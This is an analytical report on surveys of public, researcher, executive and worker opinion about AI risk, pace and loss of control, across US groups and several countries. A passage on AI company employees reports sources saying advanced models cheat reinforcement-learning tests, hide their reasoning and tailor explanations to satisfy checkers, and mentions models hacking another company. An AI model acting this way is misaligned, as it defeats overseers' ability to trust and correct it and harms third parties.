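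Other polls from 2026 differ on which age group worries more. The AP-NORC figures in Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026) and the ABC/Post/Ipsos results in The Pulse of NH suggest that younger people do. YouGov (2026), in May, and AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that older people do. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found almost no age difference in views on the pace of AI, but a clear one in views on what AI will do to society.

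| Poll (2026) | Answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | AI is advancing too quickly | 61–65% in every age group | 61–65% in every age group |
| YouGov, May | AI is moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65+) |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60+) |
| AI Policy Institute, June | More concerned than excited | 41% (18–34) | 73% (65+) |
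| Pew, June | More concerned than excited | 55% (under 30) | 59% (65+) |
| Pew, February | AI will be negative for society | 48% (under 30) | 35% (65+) |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40+) |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for AP-NORC's ten-point gap, though not by much. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a margin of error of 2.9 points for 2,140 adults, about 1.37 times what the simple formula gives. If the sample resembled the population, about 430 respondents were under 30 and 640 were 60 or older, so the margin for the difference between them was roughly:

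1.37 × 1.96 × √(0.25 / 430 + 0.25 / 640) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points

The way pollsters recruit respondents may explain some of the disagreement. Pew, NORC and Ipsos (for ABC) used randomly recruited panels, and in their polls young people were about as negative as older people or more so. The two polls in which older people were much more worried, from the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, used opt-in panels. Young people who answer online surveys for small rewards may like technology more than other young people do. That would fit the AI Policy Institute's result but not YouGov's, because YouGov's under-30s gave much the same answer as Pew's, and the difference was among older respondents.

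Older people are also more likely to say that they don't know. In Pew's February survey, 21% of those 65 or older were unsure how AI would affect society, against 8% of those under 30. Leaving out the unsure gives these shares expecting a negative effect:

under 30: 48 / (100 − 8) ≈ 52%

65 or older: 35 / (100 − 21) ≈ 44%

The adjustment narrows the gap from 13 points to 8, and the gap on AI's effect on people's own lives from 9 points to about 3. Much of the apparent extra pessimism among young people comes from their being more willing to give an opinion.

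The evidence shows that young Americans have caught up with older ones in general worry about AI, but not that they have overtaken them. Pew has asked the same question throughout, and older people are still slightly more worried. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, and by 13 points among those under 30. The polls in which young people are clearly more negative asked different questions, and there are no answers to those questions from 2023 for comparison.

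It isn't clear why worry kept growing among the young. They use chatbots the most, so they may have noticed the improvement most. People in their 30s and 40s use them nearly as much (61%, against 66% of those under 30) and are slightly more likely to use them daily, yet their worry rose by only 3 points after 2023.

Jobs are another possible explanation for the trend by age. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with 63% of people 65 or older. However, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Young people also lean Democratic, and Democrats became more worried in the same years, so party may partly explain the trend.

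Familiarity with AI has not reassured young adults. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten adults overall. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of under-30s thought chatbots hurt their creativity, while 25% thought they helped.

### Sex, education, income and religion

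Women are more worried than men. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. That 18-point gap is twice the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the same poll. Fox News also found that women were more likely than men to favor slower development.

Men have used AI more than women for many purposes, which could make it seem more useful and less strange to them. YouGov found that 31% of men and 20% of women had used it to draft or proofread text, and 19% of men and 7% of women had used it to help write code. In a British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity. But use does not always reduce worry, since people under 30 use AI the most and are not the calmest group in the country.

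The pattern is similar for education. In a March 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 73% of college graduates had used AI, compared with 60% of other adults. In the April 2026 Fox News poll, 60% of women without a college degree viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 54% of all voters (*Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

In Switzerland, differences between the language regions grew between early 2022 and the summer of 2023, and Baumann and colleagues found that gaps by sex and education widened too. The even rise Pew found across ages and parties is therefore not a general rule, and the pattern may differ for other divisions or in other countries.

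Income may divide Americans most sharply. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in The American Prospect's *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (2025), people in households earning more than $200,000 a year thought by three to one that AI would do them more good than harm in daily life. Those earning less than $50,000 thought by two to one that it would do more harm. The article argues against the AI industry, and the top income group is a small part of any sample, but other polls show the same pattern. In April 2026, 54% of voters in households with at least $100,000 viewed AI favorably, against 43% of all voters. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of people earning under $50,000 worried about losing work to AI, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes.

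Many better-off people see a risk to others. In Fox News' December poll, 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 37% of those earning less. Some of the better-off may expect the gap to widen in their favor.

There is little evidence on religion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 32% of evangelical Christians strongly agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, compared with 24% of other respondents, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. The difference could reflect religious belief or party, since many evangelicals vote Republican and Republicans were more worried than Democrats at the time. In 2026 Fox News found that 52% of Catholic voters viewed AI favorably, which suggests that religious Americans don't share a single view, though the figure doesn't cover evangelicals.

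### The parties trade places

In that May 2023 poll, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 thought AI could threaten humanity's future, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Pew found a similar gap in general worry about AI that summer. By June 2025 Republicans and Democrats were equally worried, and a year later the share who were worried was 7 points higher among Democrats.

Most of the partisan shift in worry about AI came from liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. Pew found that between 2023 and 2026, worry rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It hardly changed among moderates in both parties.

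YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of the human race. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Conservatives became more comfortable with AI in daily life without becoming less concerned about extinction, while liberals became more worried about both. The speed of AI progress does not easily explain why concern about extinction rose 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

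The size of the party gap depends heavily on the question:

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
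| YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, about two thirds said that the government had done too little about AI. The parties were 24 points apart on AI regulation, at 77% and 53%, which is slightly wider than the gap AP-NORC found on pace. The survey nevertheless has a reputation for showing that the parties agree. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports those two figures but describes the gap as almost nothing.

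AI looked less partisan than other issues on a different question, about whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would have handled each issue better. The parties were 65 points apart on AI, compared with 75 on immigration and 76 on inflation. On AI, 24% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same job, compared with only 7% on immigration. Majorities of both parties want more regulation, and many people don't yet associate AI with either side, but this falls short of a consensus.

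Republicans and Democrats differ least on safeguards that few people would oppose. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of 1 to 5 points on the off switch, on having Congress address the risk of losing control, and on not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they control it. The gaps are wider on how well the government has done and how dangerous AI is, and a Republican who wants an off switch may still think the danger is small.

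The September Politico poll falls between these two. Adding up the answers listed by The Blaze shows that 34% of Trump's 2024 voters and 43% of Harris's thought AI posed a significant risk of destroying humanity or would almost certainly do so. In each group, 17% chose the most extreme answer. The groups differed more on whether to pause AI development, which 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters favored.

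The partisan gap in views on the pace of AI appears to have widened over the summer, from 5 or 9 points in YouGov's polls to 22 in AP-NORC's. In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and called warnings about AI a hoax, and Republicans may have followed his lead. But the polls used different panels and answer options, so part of the increase may not be real.

### Why the parties may be dividing

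Democrats' distrust of the government in charge of regulating AI gives them a reason to be more worried, apart from the technology itself. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to trust the European Union to do so, at 54% compared with a third. Trust in the government can't be the whole explanation, because Republican worry had slipped from 59% to 55% by 2024, when Biden was still president.

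Democrats have also taken up other objections to AI. The share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican share hardly changed. In the Annenberg survey, half of employed Democrats and about a third of employed Republicans worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* reports that about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in 2026, up from about half a year earlier, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. These worries don't depend on AI escaping human control, but people who come to dislike AI over its electricity use may be more ready to believe the worst about it, which could help explain why extinction fears rose among liberals.

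Warnings from famous people may now persuade liberals more than conservatives. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by Engagious, a political message-testing consultancy, describes a test of the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Both groups supported the proposed safety policies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the result holds more widely, such warnings can no longer produce a rise like that of 2023, when worry grew about equally in both parties.

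People who expect AI to progress quickly don't always worry about its speed. The Los Angeles Times quotes Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who expects AI to keep progressing quickly once it gets going. "So the speed doesn't really bother me," she said.

### Nervous countries and hopeful ones

The 2023 jump in worry also occurred outside the United States. Ipsos asks people in many countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, gives the average across countries as 39% in the 2022 edition of the survey, which Ipsos published before ChatGPT existed, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. The list of countries changed a little from year to year, but this 13-point rise followed by a plateau closely resembles the pattern Pew found in the United States.

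People also became slightly more positive. The average share who thought such products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, and the share rose in 18 of the 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both years. Some of the largest increases were in countries that had been among the most skeptical, including Germany and France, where the share rose by 10 points in each.

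Countries differ far more from one another than they changed over time. These are some of the results from April and May 2024, when Ipsos interviewed 23,685 adults in 32 countries:

| Country | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks |
|---|---|
| China | 83% |
| Indonesia | 80% |
| Thailand | 77% |
| Mexico | 70% |
| India | 62% |
| Great Britain | 46% |
| Australia | 44% |
| Canada | 40% |
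| United States | 39% |
| Netherlands | 36% |

English-speaking countries were generally the most nervous and the least excited. China, South Korea and Indonesia were more excited and less nervous, though Japan didn't fit this pattern. Americans were also toward the worried end in Pew's 2025 international survey. Half were more concerned than excited, a higher share than in many of the 24 other countries, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

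China is evidence that people can expect AI to bring fast change without fearing it. In the Ipsos survey, 86% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, compared with 58% of Americans. Yet 80% of the Chinese respondents said AI products made them excited, compared with 34% of Americans.

One possible explanation for the ranking is that people in some countries expect AI to bring more economic benefit. Some 72% of Chinese respondents thought AI would improve their country's economy, compared with fewer than a quarter in the United States, Canada, Sweden, Belgium and the Netherlands. Another is that they have more trust in regulators. In a KPMG study from early 2023, cited by Axios, 86% of people in China, 70% in India and 60% in Singapore were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States,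 47% in Japan and 45% in Britain. Both explanations fit the ranking fairly well, but they may be partly circular, because someone who feels good about AI will probably also expect it to help the economy and expect the government to manage it.

The contrast may also be exaggerated. Online panels in countries such as India and Brazil are unrepresentative, as Kelley and colleagues warned. The people easiest to reach online may have the most to gain from new technology. In China, where the state promotes AI, some people may hesitate to criticize it to a pollster.

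In Britain, warnings about AI appear to have affected what people do as well as what they think. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which 37% wanted developers to pause work on the most powerful AI systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted them to stop altogether. Almost one in four said they had cut down on AI or given it up because of the warnings, including about a third of those aged 18 to 34. Young people probably use AI more, so more of them have something to cut back on. Self-reports of behavior also tend to be unreliable.

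### Losing control, as seen from Russia and Sweden

These international surveys measured general attitudes, but a Russian poll measured fear of losing control directly. From 3 to 6 November 2026, the research company Russian Field and the popular science magazine *Naked Science* asked 1,800 adults online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The fears were definitely justified according to 18% and rather justified according to 41%, a total of 59%, which Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) rounds up to "more than 60%". Another 31% thought them exaggerated and 10% couldn't say. The 59% is close to the 62% of American voters in October's Reuters/Ipsos poll. The Russian majority is a little more convincing because the question set out both sides.

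The share of Russians who called the fears justified rose with age, from 49% of those under 30 to 55% and 62% in the middle age groups and 68% of those aged 60 or older. This looks like the American pattern of 2023, and it suggests that young Americans' growing worry since then has more to do with their country than with being young at a time of fast AI progress.

Swedes were less likely to expect a loss of control, at least in 2024. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to take part between June and October that year, and 1,026 did. Respondents said whether AI would or would not lead to six developments:

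| Development | Expect it to happen |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% |

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could do every job, although a machine much cleverer than people could presumably do most of their work. Some respondents may have thought of jobs that take more than intelligence, like nursing or plumbing. Others may have answered the superintelligence question from a general sense that AI is threatening, without imagining what such a machine could do.

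Fors Connolly and colleagues then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. It produced three groups. Optimists, 47% of the sample, expected benefits and few harms. Skeptics, 11%, expected little of either. The remaining 42% were ambivalent: 81% of them expected medical breakthroughs, and 65% expected machines beyond human control. Multiplying out gives the ambivalent group's part in the total:

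0.42 × 65% ≈ 27 percentage points, out of 33.9

About four in five of the Swedes who expected an uncontrollable machine belonged to a group that expected a great deal of good from AI. For most of them, the fear seems to come from taking AI seriously rather than rejecting it.

In Sweden, education best predicted which group people belonged to. Compared with everyone else, people with some post-secondary education had 1.69 times the odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents, and 2.56 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics. Age made no significant difference. Men's odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic were 1.49 times women's, so the American finding that women worry more doesn't fully apply to Sweden.

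Respondents also estimated when each development would happen, generally placing the medical breakthroughs 6 to 10 years away and machines that could do every job more than 20 years away. It seems many Swedes could believe that people would one day lose control of AI without expecting it soon.

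## Who worries: AI researchers, executives, workers and officials

AI researchers could see how quickly AI was improving in 2023 without relying on news coverage. If fast progress by itself makes people afraid of losing control, researchers should have become more afraid that year too.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023 they offered each person $50 to take part, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those they reached. They had asked many of the same questions about fourteen months earlier, before ChatGPT was released.

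Respondents in both rounds estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some also estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Estimate | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
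| Chance that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, average | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Chance that failure to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, median | 10% | 10% |
| The same, average | 20.5% | 19.4% |

The date in the first row had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved by 13 years in little more than one. Meanwhile the estimates of danger stayed almost where they were. Only 149 people had answered the general extinction question in 2022, so the margin of error for the change in the average is fairly wide:

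1.96 × √(22.1² / 149 + 23² / 1,321) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

The answers had standard deviations of 22.1 and 23 in the two years. A rise of two or three points could have gone unnoticed, but not a large one. On a separate question with more respondents, the average chance they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

So researchers came to expect very capable AI much sooner without coming to see it as more dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that speed causes the fear. One possible explanation is that the extinction questions in the table have no deadline, and a disaster that arrives earlier is not necessarily more likely. But anyone who thought humanity needed the lost 13 years to prepare should have raised their estimate of the risk. Another possible explanation is that researchers had already considered the dangers before 2023, while much of the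 public was thinking about them for the first time.

Researchers were also far less eager than the public to slow down. Asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower one, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In the AI Policy Institute's poll that July, American voters preferred slowing down to speeding up by 72% to 8%. Most researchers (70%) did think society should prioritize work on safety more than it did, but 55% thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

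### How far to trust the researchers' numbers

The estimates depend heavily on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. Half the respondents estimated the probability of human-level machines by given years, and half estimated the years by which that probability would reach given levels. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Respondents also gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047 but of automating every occupation only by 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

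The extinction figures have a similar problem. Failure to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause evidently made the disaster easier to imagine. The often repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction relies on the more specific wording. The share was closer to 40% on the other questions. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw examples of other unlikely events.

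Researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates and may have been keener to take part, which would skew the results. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to prevent this and found no sign of a large bias, but 85% of the people they reached didn't respond.

These objections apply mostly to the figures from each survey and less to the change between years, because Grace and colleagues repeated the wording and found that researchers from the conferences covered in 2022 answered much like the rest. Still, the 13-year shift may exaggerate how much researchers' detailed expectations changed. The expected dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Perhaps ChatGPT changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their view of any particular ability.

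Even the revised dates were too late in at least one case. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

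A newer panel gives surprisingly late dates for AI that outperforms professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's date as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047.

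Those dates assume that the milestone arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. To find the date with an even chance overall, one has to look further along the forecast:

0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

If such AI arrives this century, experts see a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The midpoint, a 62.5% chance, falls around 2057, though this is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers. That is ten years later than the date from 2023, even though the milestone leaves out physical work and AI has progressed quickly in the three years since. The most likely reason is that the institute asked different people. Its test was also demanding, since more than half of its panel would have to agree that such AI existed.

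### Experts and the public

In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues at Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences.

| Answer | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
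| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will harm me personally | 43% | 15% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in my life | 55% | 57% |

These results apply only to the experts surveyed, because nobody has a full list of AI experts to weight the answers against. Among them, 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies.

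The lower half of the table shows that experts were about as worried as the public about false information and bias, and 56% feared that the government would regulate AI too little. They were also as likely as the public to want more control over AI in their own lives. Some people who understand the technology therefore also fear being shut out of decisions about it.

The experts' enthusiasm is also consistent with the findings of Grace and colleagues. A researcher can be excited about AI in daily life and still think there is a 10% chance that it ends in disaster. Of the researchers surveyed in 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level machines were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

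### Disagreeing about speed, disagreeing about danger

Experts and the public could disagree because they expect different things to happen, or because they expect the same things and judge them differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel helps to separate the two, because members of the public answered many of its questions as well. One was about when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success:

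| Group | Expected date | Expect AI to be good for the US over the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

The groups that expected faster progress were more hopeful. If expecting fast progress were enough to frighten people, we would see the opposite. But the comparison covers only three groups, and they differ in more than their forecasts. People who work in AI, for example, have more to gain from it.

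Researchers and the public can also make similar forecasts but differ in how cautious they are. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would be able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. In both groups, the median date for a 50% chance was 2050. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, compared with 17% of researchers, and 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate the matter immediately, compared with 41% of researchers.

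Anthropic's staff and the American public largely agreed about what AI could already do, but staff expected it to improve faster, according to *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Anthropic, which put most of the same questions to 1,334 of its staff. Among staff, 91% thought AI was likely to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

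The staff had seen more than the public, including models the public hadn't seen. They also work for a company whose value depends on fast progress, and people who don't believe in fast progress are less likely to apply. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that a second Morning Consult poll in September, of 7,613 adults, put the Nobel figure at 44%. The margin of error for a change between samples this large is about 1.5 points. So within weeks, Americans can change their minds about what AI will do, even though the share of voters who think it could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as a year earlier.

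### Fifty chief executives

In June 2023, about two weeks after the extinction statement, news outlets reported that 42% of chief executives thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The figure came from a poll at the Yale CEO Summit, a virtual event that Fortune (2023) describes as invitation-only. Of the 119 respondents, 34% said this could happen in ten years, 8% said five years, and 58% said it could never happen and they were "not worried".

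The headline therefore rests on about 50 people. A random sample of 119 would have a margin of error of 9 points either way, but this sample consisted of people who had accepted a Yale professor's invitation, and no formula can correct for that selection. The answers also add up to 100% without including an option for executives who thought the danger was real but 30 years away, or who didn't know.

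A second question suggests that the executives hadn't settled on a meaning for "catastrophe". Egan, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, reports that 58% said people were not overstating the potential catastrophe from AI. If 58% thought AI could never destroy humanity and 58% thought the talk of catastrophe was not overblown, at least 16% must have thought both:

58 + 58 − 100 = 16

Presumably they had some lesser catastrophe in mind.

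The poll shows that in June 2023 dozens of powerful people agreed with an alarming sentence about AI, and that many of them ran ordinary businesses. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, which were not selling chatbots. Most respondents were not hostile to the technology, since 87% said its opportunities were not overstated. The poll can't establish what chief executives in general believed, or whether their opinions had changed, since there was no earlier poll.

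### Inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies expect the fastest progress, and some of them are among the most frightened people. Their worries were public by March 2024, when *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the American government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading laboratories.

By late July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of AI abilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Unlike the extinction statement, this one gives speed as the reason for the danger.

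The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, because no company or country dares to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably helped to attract senior names. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. Employees were already circulating the petition when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and it became public days later.

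In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible cybersecurity risks. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The following month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone down in public what they say in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Another researcher, Sam Marks, said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors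 (Fortune, 2026).

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story published on 24 November, is based on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Daily Sabah's summary gives two reasons. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests and can learn to cheat instead of doing the work. The other is that models increasingly hide their reasoning, and the most advanced ones sometimes give explanations designed to satisfy the people checking them. Some of the sources thought engineers could fix these problems, and others wanted training to stop.

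In their replies, spokespeople for Anthropic and OpenAI did not dispute the basic worry. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

These sources don't show how common this fear is among staff. The 1,171 signatories chose to sign, Mills spoke to people who were willing to talk to a reporter, and the remark about senior employees is one insider's impression. A company that advertises its concern for safety, as Anthropic does, will also attract people who were already worried. An anonymous survey of all staff would be better evidence than another open letter.

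The employees' testimony still deserves more weight than their numbers alone would give it, because they describe systems that nobody outside the companies has tested. The suspicion that such warnings are marketing is as weak for them as it was for Hinton. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading on the day of the Axios story, although shares fall for many reasons.

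These employees and the hopeful forecasters on the institute's panel both expect rapid progress, but they seem to disagree about whether anyone knows how to control the result. Marks said that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". People who believe that will worry that faster progress leaves less time to find a real method, while those who think ordinary engineering can solve the problem will expect the same progress to bring an earlier cure for cancer.

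### Writers, actors and other workers

Workers made their clearest demands about AI in 2023 during the Hollywood strikes. The demands concerned the use of AI in film and television, not the loss of control over machines. Writers went on strike on 2 May, the day after news of Hinton's resignation. Pay was the main issue, but their union also wanted a contract under which AI couldn't write or rewrite scripts, studios couldn't use its output as source material, and nobody could train AI on the writers' work. The studios at first offered annual meetings to discuss the technology. Actors joined the strike in July. They wanted studios to ask for their consent and pay them before creating or using digital copies of their faces and voices.

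Both unions won much of what they wanted. The writers' new contract let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but studios couldn't force them to use it and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave them. The contract didn't settle whether writers' work could be used to train AI.

The strikers were worried about who would give AI systems their instructions, so even a system that obeyed every instruction would not have reassured them. They feared being shut out. A contract could relieve that fear, but not the fear of a runaway system, because a union can't bargain with one.

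Speed did matter to the writers in one practical way, because anything left out of their contract would have to wait until it expired in May 2026. Over roughly the contract's term, the time horizon of the best models on software tasks went from about four minutes to about 12 hours, so an annual meeting would have been a poor way to keep up.

Far more Americans fear that AI will replace workers than fear that it will act on its own. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 people in November and December 2025, and 64% feared that AI would cost jobs. This was the most common fear in every state. Becoming dependent on AI for thinking worried 56%, and AI going rogue came last on the list at 27%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

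The two fears also seem to respond differently to experience. In Anthropic's survey of 81,000 Claude users, people whose jobs AI could more easily do were more worried about displacement, and so were those whose work AI had sped up the most (*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026)). Sacher and colleagues found that, among both American workers and Anthropic's staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong in both groups, so they seem to reason alike about jobs and differ mainly in how much they think AI will be able to do.

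That supports the speed explanation better than any of the data on extinction, but it concerns jobs. It is also only a correlation, and the people who hand the most work to AI may already have thought their jobs were at risk. Haslberger and colleagues found no such effect of using ChatGPT in a 2023 experiment.

### Governments on pace and control

Officials took up the fear of losing control of AI within months of the famous warnings, but few concluded that AI should slow down. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they trained unusually large models and to share the results of safety tests. The order defined dangerous models to include those that could evade human control through deception. Biden cited the speed of AI's progress as a reason for the United States to lead.

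Two days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. They warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control", and called it urgent to understand these risks because AI was changing so rapidly. The declaration did not limit how fast anyone could develop AI. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

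Surveys of politicians are rare. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Democrats supported regulating AI in both years, and by 2023 a majority of Republicans did too. This growth in support resembles the rise in worry that Pew found across both parties. The officials expected more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Local officials also have little say over how companies train their models.

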